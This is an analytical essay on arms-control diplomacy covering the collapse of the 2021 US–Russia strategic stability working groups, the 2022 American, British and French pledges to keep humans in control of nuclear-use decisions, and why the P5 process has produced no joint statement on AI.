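The link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers stayed open through Russia's annexation of Crimea and its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 the United States sent 1,182 notices under New START and received 891 from Russia, close to the usual numbers. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty and made its return conditional on Washington ending support for Ukraine's defence. The United States continued to send notices voluntarily until June, hoping Moscow would resume.

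TIME reported later in 2023 that American officials expected Russia's notices to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. But Russia still announced ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement, and the operators still exchanged messages every two hours.

The most likely reason for the difference is who benefits from each notice. A New START notice tells the other side about the sender's nuclear forces, so withholding it puts pressure on a rival. A launch notice also protects the sender, because it makes the rival less likely to mistake a missile test for an attack. The centres' daily work helps too, because technical staff exchange messages out of public view, without summits or photographs that officials would have to explain at home. A working group requires officials to meet, and cancelling a meeting is an easy way to show anger, as Washington did over Crimea and Beijing did over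 the indictments.

It is less clear how much of the cyber arrangement survives. The American centre still listed international cyber incidents among its subjects in December 2024 (Gamberini, 2024, *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)*), but it deals with many countries, and there is no public sign of whether Moscow would still answer an inquiry. A cyber inquiry also lacks the main advantage of a launch notice, because it asks a government to explain an operation that it may have good reason to deny, as Moscow did in 2016.

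## The US–Russia working groups of 2021 and their collapse

Biden and Putin restarted regular talks on nuclear weapons, called the Strategic Stability Dialogue, at their Geneva summit on 16 June 2021. In February they had extended New START for five years, two days before it would have lapsed. The treaty capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The new talks were supposed to prepare for whatever came after it.

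*Joint Statement by President Biden and President Vladimir Vladimirovich Putin of Russia* (Biden and Putin, 2021) promised a dialogue to "lay the groundwork for future arms control and risk reduction measures". The three-paragraph statement does not mention AI or any other new technology. At his press conference, Biden spoke of controlling "new and dangerous and sophisticated weapons" that cut response times and make accidental war more likely (Reif and Bugos, 2021, *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue*). Some military AI would fit that description, but Biden named no weapons and may have been thinking of hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound.

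The two governments wanted different agendas. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, listed the successor to New START, the end of the INF Treaty and Russia's new nuclear systems as topics, and left open whether to add space, cyber "or other areas". Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov wanted to discuss everything that affects strategic stability, nuclear or not, offensive or defensive. Russian officials called this a "new security equation". In an essay from about December 2021, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's chief negotiator, wanted it to cover precise conventional weapons that could cripple Russia's deterrent in a first strike, and saw "no way to avoid" including missile defence.

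The Russian agenda was broad enough to include AI. In Interfax's August 2021 interview, *Deputy Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov*, Ryabkov said that space and "other new technologies and capabilities" in the military sphere belonged in the equation. But putting these issues in one equation would have linked them, as Gorbachev's package at Reykjavik did. Progress on AI could easily have ended up waiting for progress on American missile defences, which Washington had long refused to negotiate over.

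### The evidence that AI came up

The first meeting was in Geneva on 28 July. Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman led a US team that included officials from the Defense and Energy departments. A senior State Department official afterwards told reporters anonymously that the discussion had gone beyond traditional nuclear arms control. According to AP's *US, Russia hold 'professional' arms talks despite tensions*, the agenda "delved into" the use of space and AI, along with cyber issues related to nuclear weapons. Reif and Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Expected to Continue Stability Talks*, write more cautiously that the two sides "touched on" the strategic implications of AI.

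Both reports seem to rely on the same anonymous briefing, which is the best evidence that the two governments discussed AI. The briefing does not establish who raised the subject or what anyone said about it, and neither government mentioned AI in its public account of the meeting. The official who gave the briefing also said that the two sides had not discussed missile defence in detail, although it was Russia's main grievance, so any discussion of AI was probably brief.

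The evidence that AI was discussed at the second meeting, on 30 September, is weaker. That day Arab News carried an AFP report, citing the Swiss news agency ATS, that the delegations were expected to discuss new technologies, space and AI, but afterwards an American official said only that they had covered "a variety of issues". Ryabkov later wrote that the first two meetings were mainly about the "default settings" and structure of the dialogue.

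Washington probably had little to propose on AI anyway. In mid-2021 Chris McGuire, then at the White House and formerly the State Department's lead expert on US-Russian nuclear arms control, suggested declaring that the United States would not use AI to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He recalled on ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do that.

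### What the second group was for

At the September meeting, the two sides set up two working groups. The Working Group on Principles and Objectives for Future Arms Control was to consider what should follow New START. The name of the other, the Working Group on Capabilities and Actions with Strategic Effects, covered far more than nuclear weapons. A conventional missile accurate enough to destroy a silo removes a nuclear weapon from the other side's force just as a nuclear strike would, and a cyberattack on an early-warning radar could also have a strategic effect.

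Anatoly Antonov, Russia's ambassador in Washington, gave the fullest public description of the group's purpose. In TASS's *Russian-US dialogue on strategic stability develops in right direction*, he said the two sides intended to discuss nuclear and non-nuclear weapons capable of strategic missions, and actions with a "strategic effect". Russia wanted to include hypersonic weapons and other precise non-nuclear arms, "including unmanned systems". Unmanned systems were the closest item on Antonov's list to AI, but the link is weak because a person can fly a drone by remote control, and he was concerned with what such weapons could hit rather than how they chose a target.

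The American aims are less clear. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, wanted the dialogue as a whole to limit new kinds of intercontinental delivery systems and to cover all nuclear warheads, including the shorter-range ones outside New START. Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*, suggested that the second group might take up hypersonic weapons and tactical nuclear weapons.

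Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, might have brought autonomy into the discussion. It would presumably have to navigate for long periods without contact with its operators, which raises the question of how much a nuclear weapon may do by itself after launch. Saalman's *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control* notes that New START did not cover Poseidon and that experts disagreed on whether it would upset the strategic balance. Ryabkov said in August that Russia would not discuss limits on such systems unless Washington also compromised, and he blamed their existence on the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

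Attacks on nuclear command systems were a more promising subject. In December 2020 Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's general staff, had warned foreign military attachés that interference with the systems controlling nuclear weapons was raising the risk of incidents. *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability* (Romashkina, 2022) quotes the warning. Romashkina, who heads information security research at IMEMO, a state institute in Moscow, treats the cyber consultations between the White House and Russia's Security Council as part of the wider dialogue. By her account, Washington wanted to talk about ransomware, while Moscow also wanted to discuss cyberattacks on military command and control. She proposed that the two countries work towards a political commitment not to launch cyberattacks on each other's strategic control systems.

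Both governments had reason to want a ban on breaking into nuclear launch networks, since neither would benefit if the other lost contact with its nuclear forces in a crisis. The ban could also have covered some uses of AI without an argument over what counts as AI, because it would have applied equally to human hackers and software agents. But a government cannot easily prove that it has stayed out of a rival's network, and Romashkina admitted that the verification problems might seem insoluble.

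Unofficial talks also took up the subject. The Stimson Center (2022), a Washington research group, published a report on a US-Russian dialogue that covered emerging technologies, cybersecurity and military incidents. An annex by the retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin discusses cruise missiles and autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The participating experts could try out ideas but could not commit either government.

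The official working group probably never met. The two sides had planned for both groups to meet before a third full session. They held that session on 10 January 2022. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, it was called "extraordinary" because the groups had not held their preliminary meetings. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later.

### From suspension to expiry

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control After the Biden-Putin Summit* (2022) describes the January session as a response to Russian military activity near Ukraine and to Moscow's demands for security assurances. Future arms control was no longer the main subject. Russia invaded on 24 February, and within two days the State Department announced that it was suspending the dialogue, according to Arms Control Today's *Russian-U.S. Arms Dialogue Remains Uncertain*.

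Washington first let the war interrupt the talks, and Moscow then adopted the same position. Vladimir Yermakov, the Russian foreign ministry's head of nuclear non-proliferation, said the dialogue was formally "frozen" and could resume once Russia had finished its operation in Ukraine, according to The Business Standard's *Russia says strategic stability dialogue with US 'frozen,' TASS reports*.

Russia's suspension of New START in February 2023 further weakened what remained of US–Russian arms control. On-site inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had never resumed. Russia now formally refused them, though it promised to respect the treaty's caps. The treaty also had a consultative commission where officials could settle disputes over compliance. Russia stopped it from meeting, according to Mallory Stewart, then the US assistant secretary of state for arms control,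 in Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024).

In June 2023 the Biden administration tried compartmentalisation, or keeping talks on one issue going despite disputes over others. Sullivan told the Arms Control Association that the United States was ready to discuss a framework to follow New START without preconditions, "rather than waiting to resolve all of our bilateral differences", Air Force Times reported. In September Washington sent Moscow a diplomatic note suggesting ways forward after the treaty. Stewart said the Russians rejected it three months later, citing American support for Ukraine.

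Unlike Gorbachev's link between missile cuts and SDI, this one left arms negotiators nothing to bargain over, because Russia's complaint in 2023 was about a war and no wording on warheads or AI could have met it. Moscow also lost little by refusing. Stewart said American intelligence believed Russia was still within New START's caps at the end of 2023, and that the United States could respond in kind. Russia was therefore getting much of the benefit of mutual restraint without talks. Washington had kept the caps but lost the inspections that had made it confident Moscow was observing them.

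Moscow may have had another reason. If fear of nuclear war made Western governments hesitate to send certain weapons to Ukraine, talks that reduced this fear would have weakened Russia's position. That would fit Moscow's conduct, but Russian officials gave a different explanation. Ryabkov has repeatedly accused Washington of seeking military superiority, according to bne IntelliNews' *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*.

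New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names two main obstacles to extending it: the war in Ukraine and American worries that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small. Ending the war would not have removed the second obstacle. President Donald Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, but Beijing refused three-way negotiations. According to Space War, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that New START had been seriously flawed.

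### Perimeter and Russia's position on nuclear AI

Russia is the only nuclear state widely known to have built a system that automates part of the decision to retaliate. According to former Soviet officers, commanders were meant to switch on the system, called Perimeter, in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and communications with the leadership had failed, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets would send launch orders to the surviving missiles while in flight.

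That much is fairly well documented, and Russian commanders have said that the system still exists. Accounts differ on the role of the human crew. In the version above, people make the last decision and Perimeter only signals that the conditions for retaliation have been met. Other accounts describe a mode in which the system could send the orders without them. The Soviet military considered a fully automatic design, but whether it built one is disputed. Outsiders don't know how far Russia has modernised Perimeter or whether it keeps the system switched on in peacetime.

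No public evidence shows that Perimeter uses machine learning. Its reported logic is a set of fixed conditions that 1980s computers could have handled. It would still count as AI under the Federation of American Scientists' broad definition, which includes rule-based software. Whether a promise to keep AI out of nuclear decisions covered Perimeter would therefore depend on how the two governments defined AI.

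Perimeter's defenders argue that it makes a hasty launch less likely. A leader who receives an uncertain warning can wait, because killing him will not prevent retaliation. The argument works only if the sensors are reliable and the crew has good judgement. It also depends on Russia's fear of losing its leadership in a first strike, the same fear behind Ryabkov's concern about precise conventional weapons. ChinaTalk, introducing its conversation with Vaddi and McGuire, even says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. As long as Moscow holds this view, it is unlikely to accept a rule that casts doubt on Perimeter.

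Russia has said little officially about AI in nuclear decisions. In May 2024 the US State Department was still pressing Russia and China to match the American declaration that only humans would decide on using nuclear weapons, TechCentral reported. Russian diplomats have argued for years in UN talks on autonomous weapons that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that a new treaty is unnecessary.

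Russia supports new rules in some fields. Russia and China drafted a space-weapons treaty together, and Antonov said in 2021 that Russia preferred legally binding agreements on arms control. The simplest explanation is that Russia favours binding limits where it fears an American lead and resists them on weapons it is still developing. It might therefore accept an agreement on nuclear AI if it came to fear an American lead there, but it would probably want something in return, most likely on missile defence.

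### What AI lost

The break ended regular meetings between officials who could have asked each other specific questions, though neither government is known to have proposed an agreement on AI. An American official could have asked whether Perimeter can send launch orders without its crew, and a Russian official could have asked what the Pentagon meant by keeping a human "in the loop". Neither would have had to believe the answer, but a government that answers in private gives its rival something to hold it to later. Even a refusal to answer would have been informative.

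Progress would also have been difficult in the second group, because missile defence, hypersonic weapons and tactical nuclear arms competed for its time and Russia wanted them all addressed together. A modest exchange about software might have been possible, but a separate agreement on AI would have been much harder. The stronger argument for the group is that it was broad enough to take up AI without negotiating a new mandate.

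The remaining channels were a poor substitute for the working groups. The risk reduction centres were not a forum for discussing doctrine. The five nuclear-weapon states continued to hold expert meetings, which Russia chaired in 2024, and Stewart said the United States was pressing for more substantive discussions there.

Perry World House now sees AI as one of the more promising ways to resume work on nuclear risk reduction, because governments are interested in managing AI even while arms control is stalled. Its new project pays particular attention to what China and the United States might accept, and includes Russia only among the "other nuclear powers".

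## The American, British and French declarations of 2022

In mid-2021, Pentagon officials thought it was weird to suggest a promise that AI would not decide on nuclear use. By the end of October 2022, the United States, Britain and France had all made roughly this promise. Britain went first, in a strategy on military AI. The three governments then made a joint pledge in a paper for the NPT's review conference, and the Pentagon included its own version in the Nuclear Posture Review, its main public statement of nuclear policy. All three texts are political declarations and are not legally binding.

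### Britain's defence AI strategy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is mainly about getting the armed forces to use more AI. Jeremy Quin, then the minister for defence procurement, published it on 15 June 2022 and told Parliament that the government wanted to modernise the forces rapidly and secure their military edge (Quin, 2022). The ministry wrote the strategy mostly for its own staff, its suppliers and allied governments, and made its nuclear promise on page 59.

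The ministry warned that AI could encourage escalation at machine speed, but thought that better modelling might help leaders avoid miscalculation. It did not rule out using AI in nuclear systems. It promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of how Britain uses AI in those systems, and encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

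The UK Ministry of Defence set out its general rules for military AI in a companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which does not contain the nuclear pledge. For other weapons, the ministry accepts that human control can sometimes consist of setting a system's limits in advance, an allowance it did not make in the nuclear pledge. It does so because a warship facing hypersonic missiles, for example, may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react.

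Ministers can change the strategy without passing a law, and they planned to refresh it after two years.

### The joint paper for the NPT conference

The NPT's members met in New York in August 2022 for a review conference originally due in 2020. Three days before it opened, France, Britain and the United States submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). Most of the governments attending had no nuclear weapons, and the paper was partly a response to the many that wanted to know what the nuclear powers were doing about their treaty obligation to pursue disarmament.

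The paper lists nine steps on risk reduction. In the seventh, the three governments promise "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which they describe as "consistent with long-standing policy". The paper does not mention AI, but the promise of human control applies to it. This is the only one of the three declarations that France joined.

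A working paper records the position of the governments that submit it and needs no vote. The United States, Britain and France wanted more than that, since they presented their steps as ones the whole conference could endorse. But the same paper condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions", which made it awkward for Russia to support any of the steps, even a promise it might otherwise have been able to accept.

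### The Nuclear Posture Review

The Pentagon published its nuclear review on 27 October 2022, in the same document as its defence strategy and missile defence review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). Congress requires these reviews by law. The Pentagon also uses them to tell allies what protection to expect and adversaries what might provoke an American nuclear response.

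The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The commitment comes at the end of a passage on accidental and unauthorised launches. There the Pentagon says that its land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, that its sensors should give the president enough time to think, and that the United States can launch while under attack but does not rely on doing so. The passage treats the human in the loop as one more safeguard against mistakes, whatever their cause, and does not mention AI.

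The law requires a nuclear posture review, but each administration sets its own policy in it. The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2023) notes that the 2022 review superseded the guidance in the first Trump administration's 2018 review. A later administration can also replace the 2022 review.

### The clause that Washington dropped

The State Department next tried to spread the pledge beyond the nuclear powers. On 16 February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, it released the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary list of 12 practices. One repeated the joint paper's promise of human control in nearly identical words, which DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* quotes.

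More than 50 countries, including China, signed a vaguer "call to action" at the summit. The organisers had not invited Russia because of the war in Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. By contrast, no other country publicly signed the February version of the American text, according to Depp (2024) in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*. That includes Britain and France, which had agreed to the nuclear sentence about six months earlier.

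Washington then negotiated changes with possible signatories. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed a new version (Steene and Jenks, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023). By the following March more than 50 had done so. The new version omitted the nuclear clause, as shown by the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, 2023).

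Depp attributes the omission to the many signatories that did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. The objection makes sense for a country that wants nuclear weapons abolished, because by signing it would have accepted a rule on how states should use them. The clause even called decisions to use them "sovereign". Such a country could firmly oppose automated launch and still refuse to sign.

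The American government does not seem to have given a public explanation. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who worked on the declaration, discussed the new text paragraph by paragraph with the military lawyer Chris Jenks, but they did not mention the missing clause. They listed among the declaration's goals norms that apply to every kind of military AI. A clause about a single weapon would have fitted awkwardly with that goal, which may have been a second reason to leave it out, though this is a guess.

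Some of the remaining provisions still apply to nuclear-armed signatories. Under these, senior officials should oversee AI in "high-consequence applications", and the November text added a call for training to guard against automation bias. Depp expected the loss of the clause to have little effect on American policy, because the posture review already contained the promise. He suggested taking that promise to the P5 process instead.

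The episode is a warning about combining nuclear weapons and conventional military AI in the same diplomatic effort. The United States wanted a broad coalition on military AI, and the nuclear clause was probably one of the obstacles. States without nuclear weapons have good reason to care about AI in conventional war, but many do not want to help write rules for a nuclear arsenal.

### The American pledge under Trump

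The defence act for fiscal 2025 gives part of the American pledge a basis in statute, through a statement of policy on AI and launch orders. Such a statement normally guides officials without creating a ban that a court could enforce. It is still harder to discard than a posture review, because Congress would have to change the law.

The statute mostly covers what happens after the president has decided, but AI will probably enter the process before then. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI's larger role will begin with early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. The posture review covers this stage because it also promises human involvement in actions critical to "informing" the president. A new administration could drop that part of the pledge more easily, since the statute mostly doesn't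 cover it.

President Trump set out his policy on military AI in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued on 5 June 2026. He ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and rescinded a memorandum Biden had signed in October 2024, according to a summary for government contractors on Mondaq (2026). He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons.

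NSPM-11 may not change anything for nuclear weapons. Neither the Mondaq summary nor AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a nuclear provision, and the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. AP does quote the memorandum as calling for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

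The Washington Examiner's August 2026 article *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* applies this to nuclear weapons in its title. That reads a lot into general language, because a system can respect the chain of command by doing exactly what a commander authorised beforehand, even if nobody approves the individual steps. The posture review, by contrast, promises that a person will be involved in every critical action.

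Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 also tells agencies to write contracts so that no company can block or disable the AI they depend on. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked for contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it for any purpose it considered lawful. The Nation (2026) listed AI in nuclear control systems as one of three areas to watch after the dispute. If AI enters those systems, the limits on it will have to come from the government, because suppliers will have little power to impose their own.

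There is no public sign that the Trump administration has abandoned the 2022 pledge. Gen. Cotton's statement to senators about keeping AI under human authority came two months into Trump's second term. The statement is consistent with the posture review but less specific, since a human can have authority over a system without taking part in each step.

### Britain and France since 2022

The British pledge has survived a change of governing party. *Nuclear Weapons*, a written answer from May 2025 by a defence minister in the Labour government (Pollard, 2025), repeats the Conservatives' promise almost word for word. It changes "any use of AI" in strategic systems to "any potential application". This might mean that Britain was not yet using AI there, but the change is weak evidence, and Pollard declined to give details.

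Lord Coaker, another defence minister, gave no more detail when a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command. He replied that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons and that the government does not discuss how command and control works. The UK Defence Journal reported the exchange under the headline *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*. That is a stronger commitment than the minister gave, because the government was still researching AI and had promised only that humans would keep political control.

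France's position is harder to follow because it made its 2022 commitment in a sentence shared with two allies. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop counted four of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states as having made such statements. Russia is the obvious exception, so they evidently thought the French commitment still stood.

### A new norm, or existing practice written down?

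Supporters think the pledges started a norm, a shared expectation about how nuclear states should behave. Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, praised the February 2023 declaration as a "building block" for international rules and singled out its promise of human control over nuclear weapons. State Department official Paul Dean called the pledge "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour" during the 2024 appeal to China and Russia, according to Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons*. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed to a similar statement, which Scharre and Depp (2026) call a valuable first step.

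The sceptical view is that the three governments gave up nothing. They said the promise matched long-standing policy, and no public evidence suggests that any of them cancelled or altered a programme to keep it. Scharre had told DefenseScoop that giving autonomy to nuclear command systems would be "crazy". If so, the governments gave up little by promising not to do it. Depp made a related point about the Political Declaration as a whole, arguing that when only like-minded states talk to each other, they write down a norm that already exists. He noted that, as of March 2024, India, Israel and Pakistan had made no statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

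The promise is also vague, which leaves each state free to decide what keeping it requires. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* considers such commitments "meaningful first steps" but finds no agreed definitions or guidelines, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. The Federation of American Scientists' participants also saw no shared understanding of what the principle required.

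The sceptics are probably right about 2022, but a promise that changes nothing when a government makes it can constrain that government later. If software becomes faster than the officers who check early-warning data, and makes fewer mistakes in tests, commanders will be tempted to remove the officers and give the president a few more minutes. On a natural reading of the joint paper and the posture review, removing them would break the pledge, because checking a warning is critical to informing the president's decision. The government would then have to keep the slower system or explain to its allies and rivals why it no longer wanted to keep the pledge.

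## AI in the P5 process

The White House had already proposed taking the nuclear pledge to the P5 process when Depp suggested in 2024 that it belonged there. The process is the only regular series of meetings on nuclear weapons that brings together American, Russian and Chinese officials, along with the British and French. By mid-2026 each of the five governments had made its own statement about keeping nuclear weapons under human control, but they had not made a joint one.

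### How the process works

Britain's defence secretary proposed the first P5 meeting in February 2008, and the five states met in London in September 2009. They wanted to reassure the NPT's other members that they were serious about their duty to pursue disarmament. In *The Potential of the P5 Process* (2025), Thomas Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state who chairs the board of the Arms Control Association, writes that some of those members called the group a cartel, though most welcomed it.

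The role of chair, also called the coordinator, rotates among the five governments, in recent years about once a year. Russia handed it to China in mid-2024, and Britain took over in September 2025. The chair calls meetings and proposes what to discuss, but the five decide by consensus, and any of them can object to the date, place, agenda or rank of the officials attending. Countryman writes that such disagreements have long been an excuse for avoiding more serious work.

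The P5 process has had modest results. In 2011 the five states set up a working group, led by China, to write a glossary of nuclear terms, so that officials using the same word would know whether they meant the same thing. The first edition took until 2015, and the five endorsed a second in December 2021. They also agreed on a common format for reporting to other NPT members. At most of their conferences, they have explained their nuclear doctrines to each other, meaning when and why they might use nuclear weapons.

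The P5's best-known product is the leaders' statement of 3 January 2022, which repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Countryman recalls that each of the five insisted on adding text that diluted it. In one of the additions, the leaders say they will strengthen their "national measures to prevent unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons". Unintended use would include a launch caused by faulty software, but the leaders left the choice of measures to each government and did not mention AI.

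The New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that presses for disarmament, called the statement a necessary effort but warned that risk reduction without disarmament would feed "the illusion that we can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely". Its reply is among the documents in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026).

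Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the statement. When Countryman wrote in March 2025, the undersecretaries and deputy ministers who had led the earlier conferences had not met since December 2021. Officials two levels below them had kept the process going, but they met less often and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction. Some participants told him that these talks were often more substantive than the senior ones.

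### The American proposals

On 2 June 2023 Jake Sullivan proposed several joint steps for the P5 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, Sullivan 2023). He wanted to begin with a shared system for announcing missile launches in advance, which he called "simply common sense". He hoped this would build momentum for further measures, and the first he named was keeping a human in the loop for the "command, control, and employment of nuclear weapons". The others were crisis communication channels, more openness about doctrine and budgets, and guardrails for non-nuclear weapons that could affect nuclear deterrence. He did not offer a draft text or define the human's role.

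Experts from the five met in Cairo eleven days later, but there is no known public account of them discussing the idea. At a bilateral meeting with China that November, Washington suggested launch notices and a crisis hotline, both similar to items on Sullivan's list. Bonnie Jenkins told senators the following May that Beijing had given no substantive response and had declined another meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*.

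On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean appealed more directly to China and Russia for a statement matching the Western declarations. Silicon UK quoted him as saying that such a statement would be "very welcome in a P5 context". Torode (2024) reported in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* that China's defence ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Fox News quoted Dean as saying that the United States had committed to ensuring the decision to use nuclear weapons "would only be made by a human being". The 2022 joint paper had gone further by also covering the actions that inform such a decision. China or Russia could have repeated Dean's version without accepting any restriction on AI in early warning.

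That difference may have mattered to Beijing. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China attended a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024 but did not sign the resulting document, which included the broader promise. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden on a sentence that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have had other reasons for not signing the Seoul document, which dealt with much more than nuclear weapons.

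### What the five have said about their meetings

Very little is public about the meetings since 2023. Under the Russian chair, officials met in Riyadh in February 2024 and in Geneva that July, but Moscow did not name the topics in its press releases. China held an expert meeting in Dubai in December 2024 and reported a "candid discussion on nuclear doctrines". Britain held two meetings between September and December 2025 on doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical ways to reduce it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies has collected these accounts, and none of them mentions AI.

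Governments write such summaries cautiously, so the omission does not prove that nobody raised AI. An official explaining a country's doctrine could easily have mentioned human control. But outside accounts also suggest that the five have not discussed AI in any depth. In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Sahil Shah regretted "the absence of structured P5 engagement" on how AI is changing relations among nuclear-armed states. He described the doctrine sessions as formal presentations that do little to test how one country interprets another's posture.

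Shah also reported that Russia, and to a lesser extent China, had resisted new risk-reduction measures but had recently been willing to discuss some specific tools. His account of the closed talks is second-hand, and he did not identify the tools, but it suggests that the British meetings went beyond prepared statements.

Track 2 talks have discussed AI in more detail. The Normandy P5 Initiative, run by the Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, brings together non-government experts from the five countries. They held a session on AI and NC3 in December 2023 and a separate meeting on the subject in June 2024, according to the Centre's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024). These experts can explore compromises that officials would hesitate to raise, but Shah warns that governments should not assume the results reach the officials who need them.

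### Why no joint statement has followed

In a November 2025 white paper, China said that relevant weapons systems should be under human control. Russia told NPT members in 2026 that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons, according to an unofficial translation by the Arms Control Association. Disagreement over the basic principle of human control therefore no longer fully explains the lack of a joint P5 statement. No government has published a draft or said who opposed one, so the likely obstacles have to be inferred from what the five states say about nuclear risk in general.

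China's priority is a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. It made that promise itself in 1964, after its first nuclear test, and sent the other four a draft treaty in 1994. In July 2024, shortly before taking the P5 chair, it again proposed a treaty or political statement and offered to discuss it in the process. The draft elements in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024) would commit each party not to use nuclear weapons first against another party "at any time and under any circumstances". The treaty would have no end date, but a party could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The elements include no way to check compliance.

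Beijing argues that such promises would reduce the role of nuclear weapons and help prevent an arms race. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) calls no first use "a logical first step" in carrying out the January 2022 statement. The paper proposes 25 elements for the NPT conference to adopt, and AI is not among them.

China also distrusts the kind of procedural measure that Sullivan proposed. In its white paper, published by China Daily, China says that no risk-reduction measure can apply to all nuclear-weapon states because their forces and circumstances differ so much. It calls for preventing crises first and accuses unnamed governments of hypocrisy for creating crises while asking others to reduce nuclear risks. In *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, Sun (2024) told NPT members that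 China would not accept offers of dialogue from countries that kept undermining its "core interests".

From this point of view, a human-control pledge does little about the main danger, because it requires a person to make the decision but leaves that person free to start a nuclear war. Still, China has not publicly made no first use a condition for a statement on AI, and Xi's agreement with Biden shows that China was willing to accept such a statement without a no-first-use commitment.

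The Western powers have their own reasons to resist no first use. The United States promises to defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, and some allies want an enemy with larger conventional forces to fear that Washington might use nuclear weapons first. Sun asked the United States to abandon this policy, known as extended deterrence. Alberque (2025), writing for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, argues that Western governments should instead insist that China threaten its neighbours less, reveal more about its arsenal and take arms control seriously. Countryman, who is more sympathetic to discussing the proposal, complained that China had circulated its paper without talking to the other four about its substance.

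Russia's main stated objection to arms talks is the war in Ukraine. After Sullivan's speech offering bilateral talks, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called his remarks "important and positive". But according to *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* (Bugos, 2023), Ryabkov maintained that Moscow would not join such talks until the United States withdrew from Ukraine. Russia kept attending P5 meetings during the war and even chaired the process, so its position there was less rigid than Ryabkov's statement suggests.

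The war also made Western governments more cautious about the process. Countryman writes that leaders in London, Paris and Washington, as well as Moscow, resisted senior meetings because they did not want to resume business as usual. Shah says that Britain was therefore cautious about raising the level of the talks or adding to the agenda. AI was easy to leave out because it was a new subject.

Russia also objects to some of the vocabulary. In comments to the UN on military AI, it accepted human control as an important constraint but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. Russia could raise the same objection to the Western formula of a human "in the loop". Whatever Russia's motives, the objection has merit because the nuclear-armed states have no agreed definition of human control.

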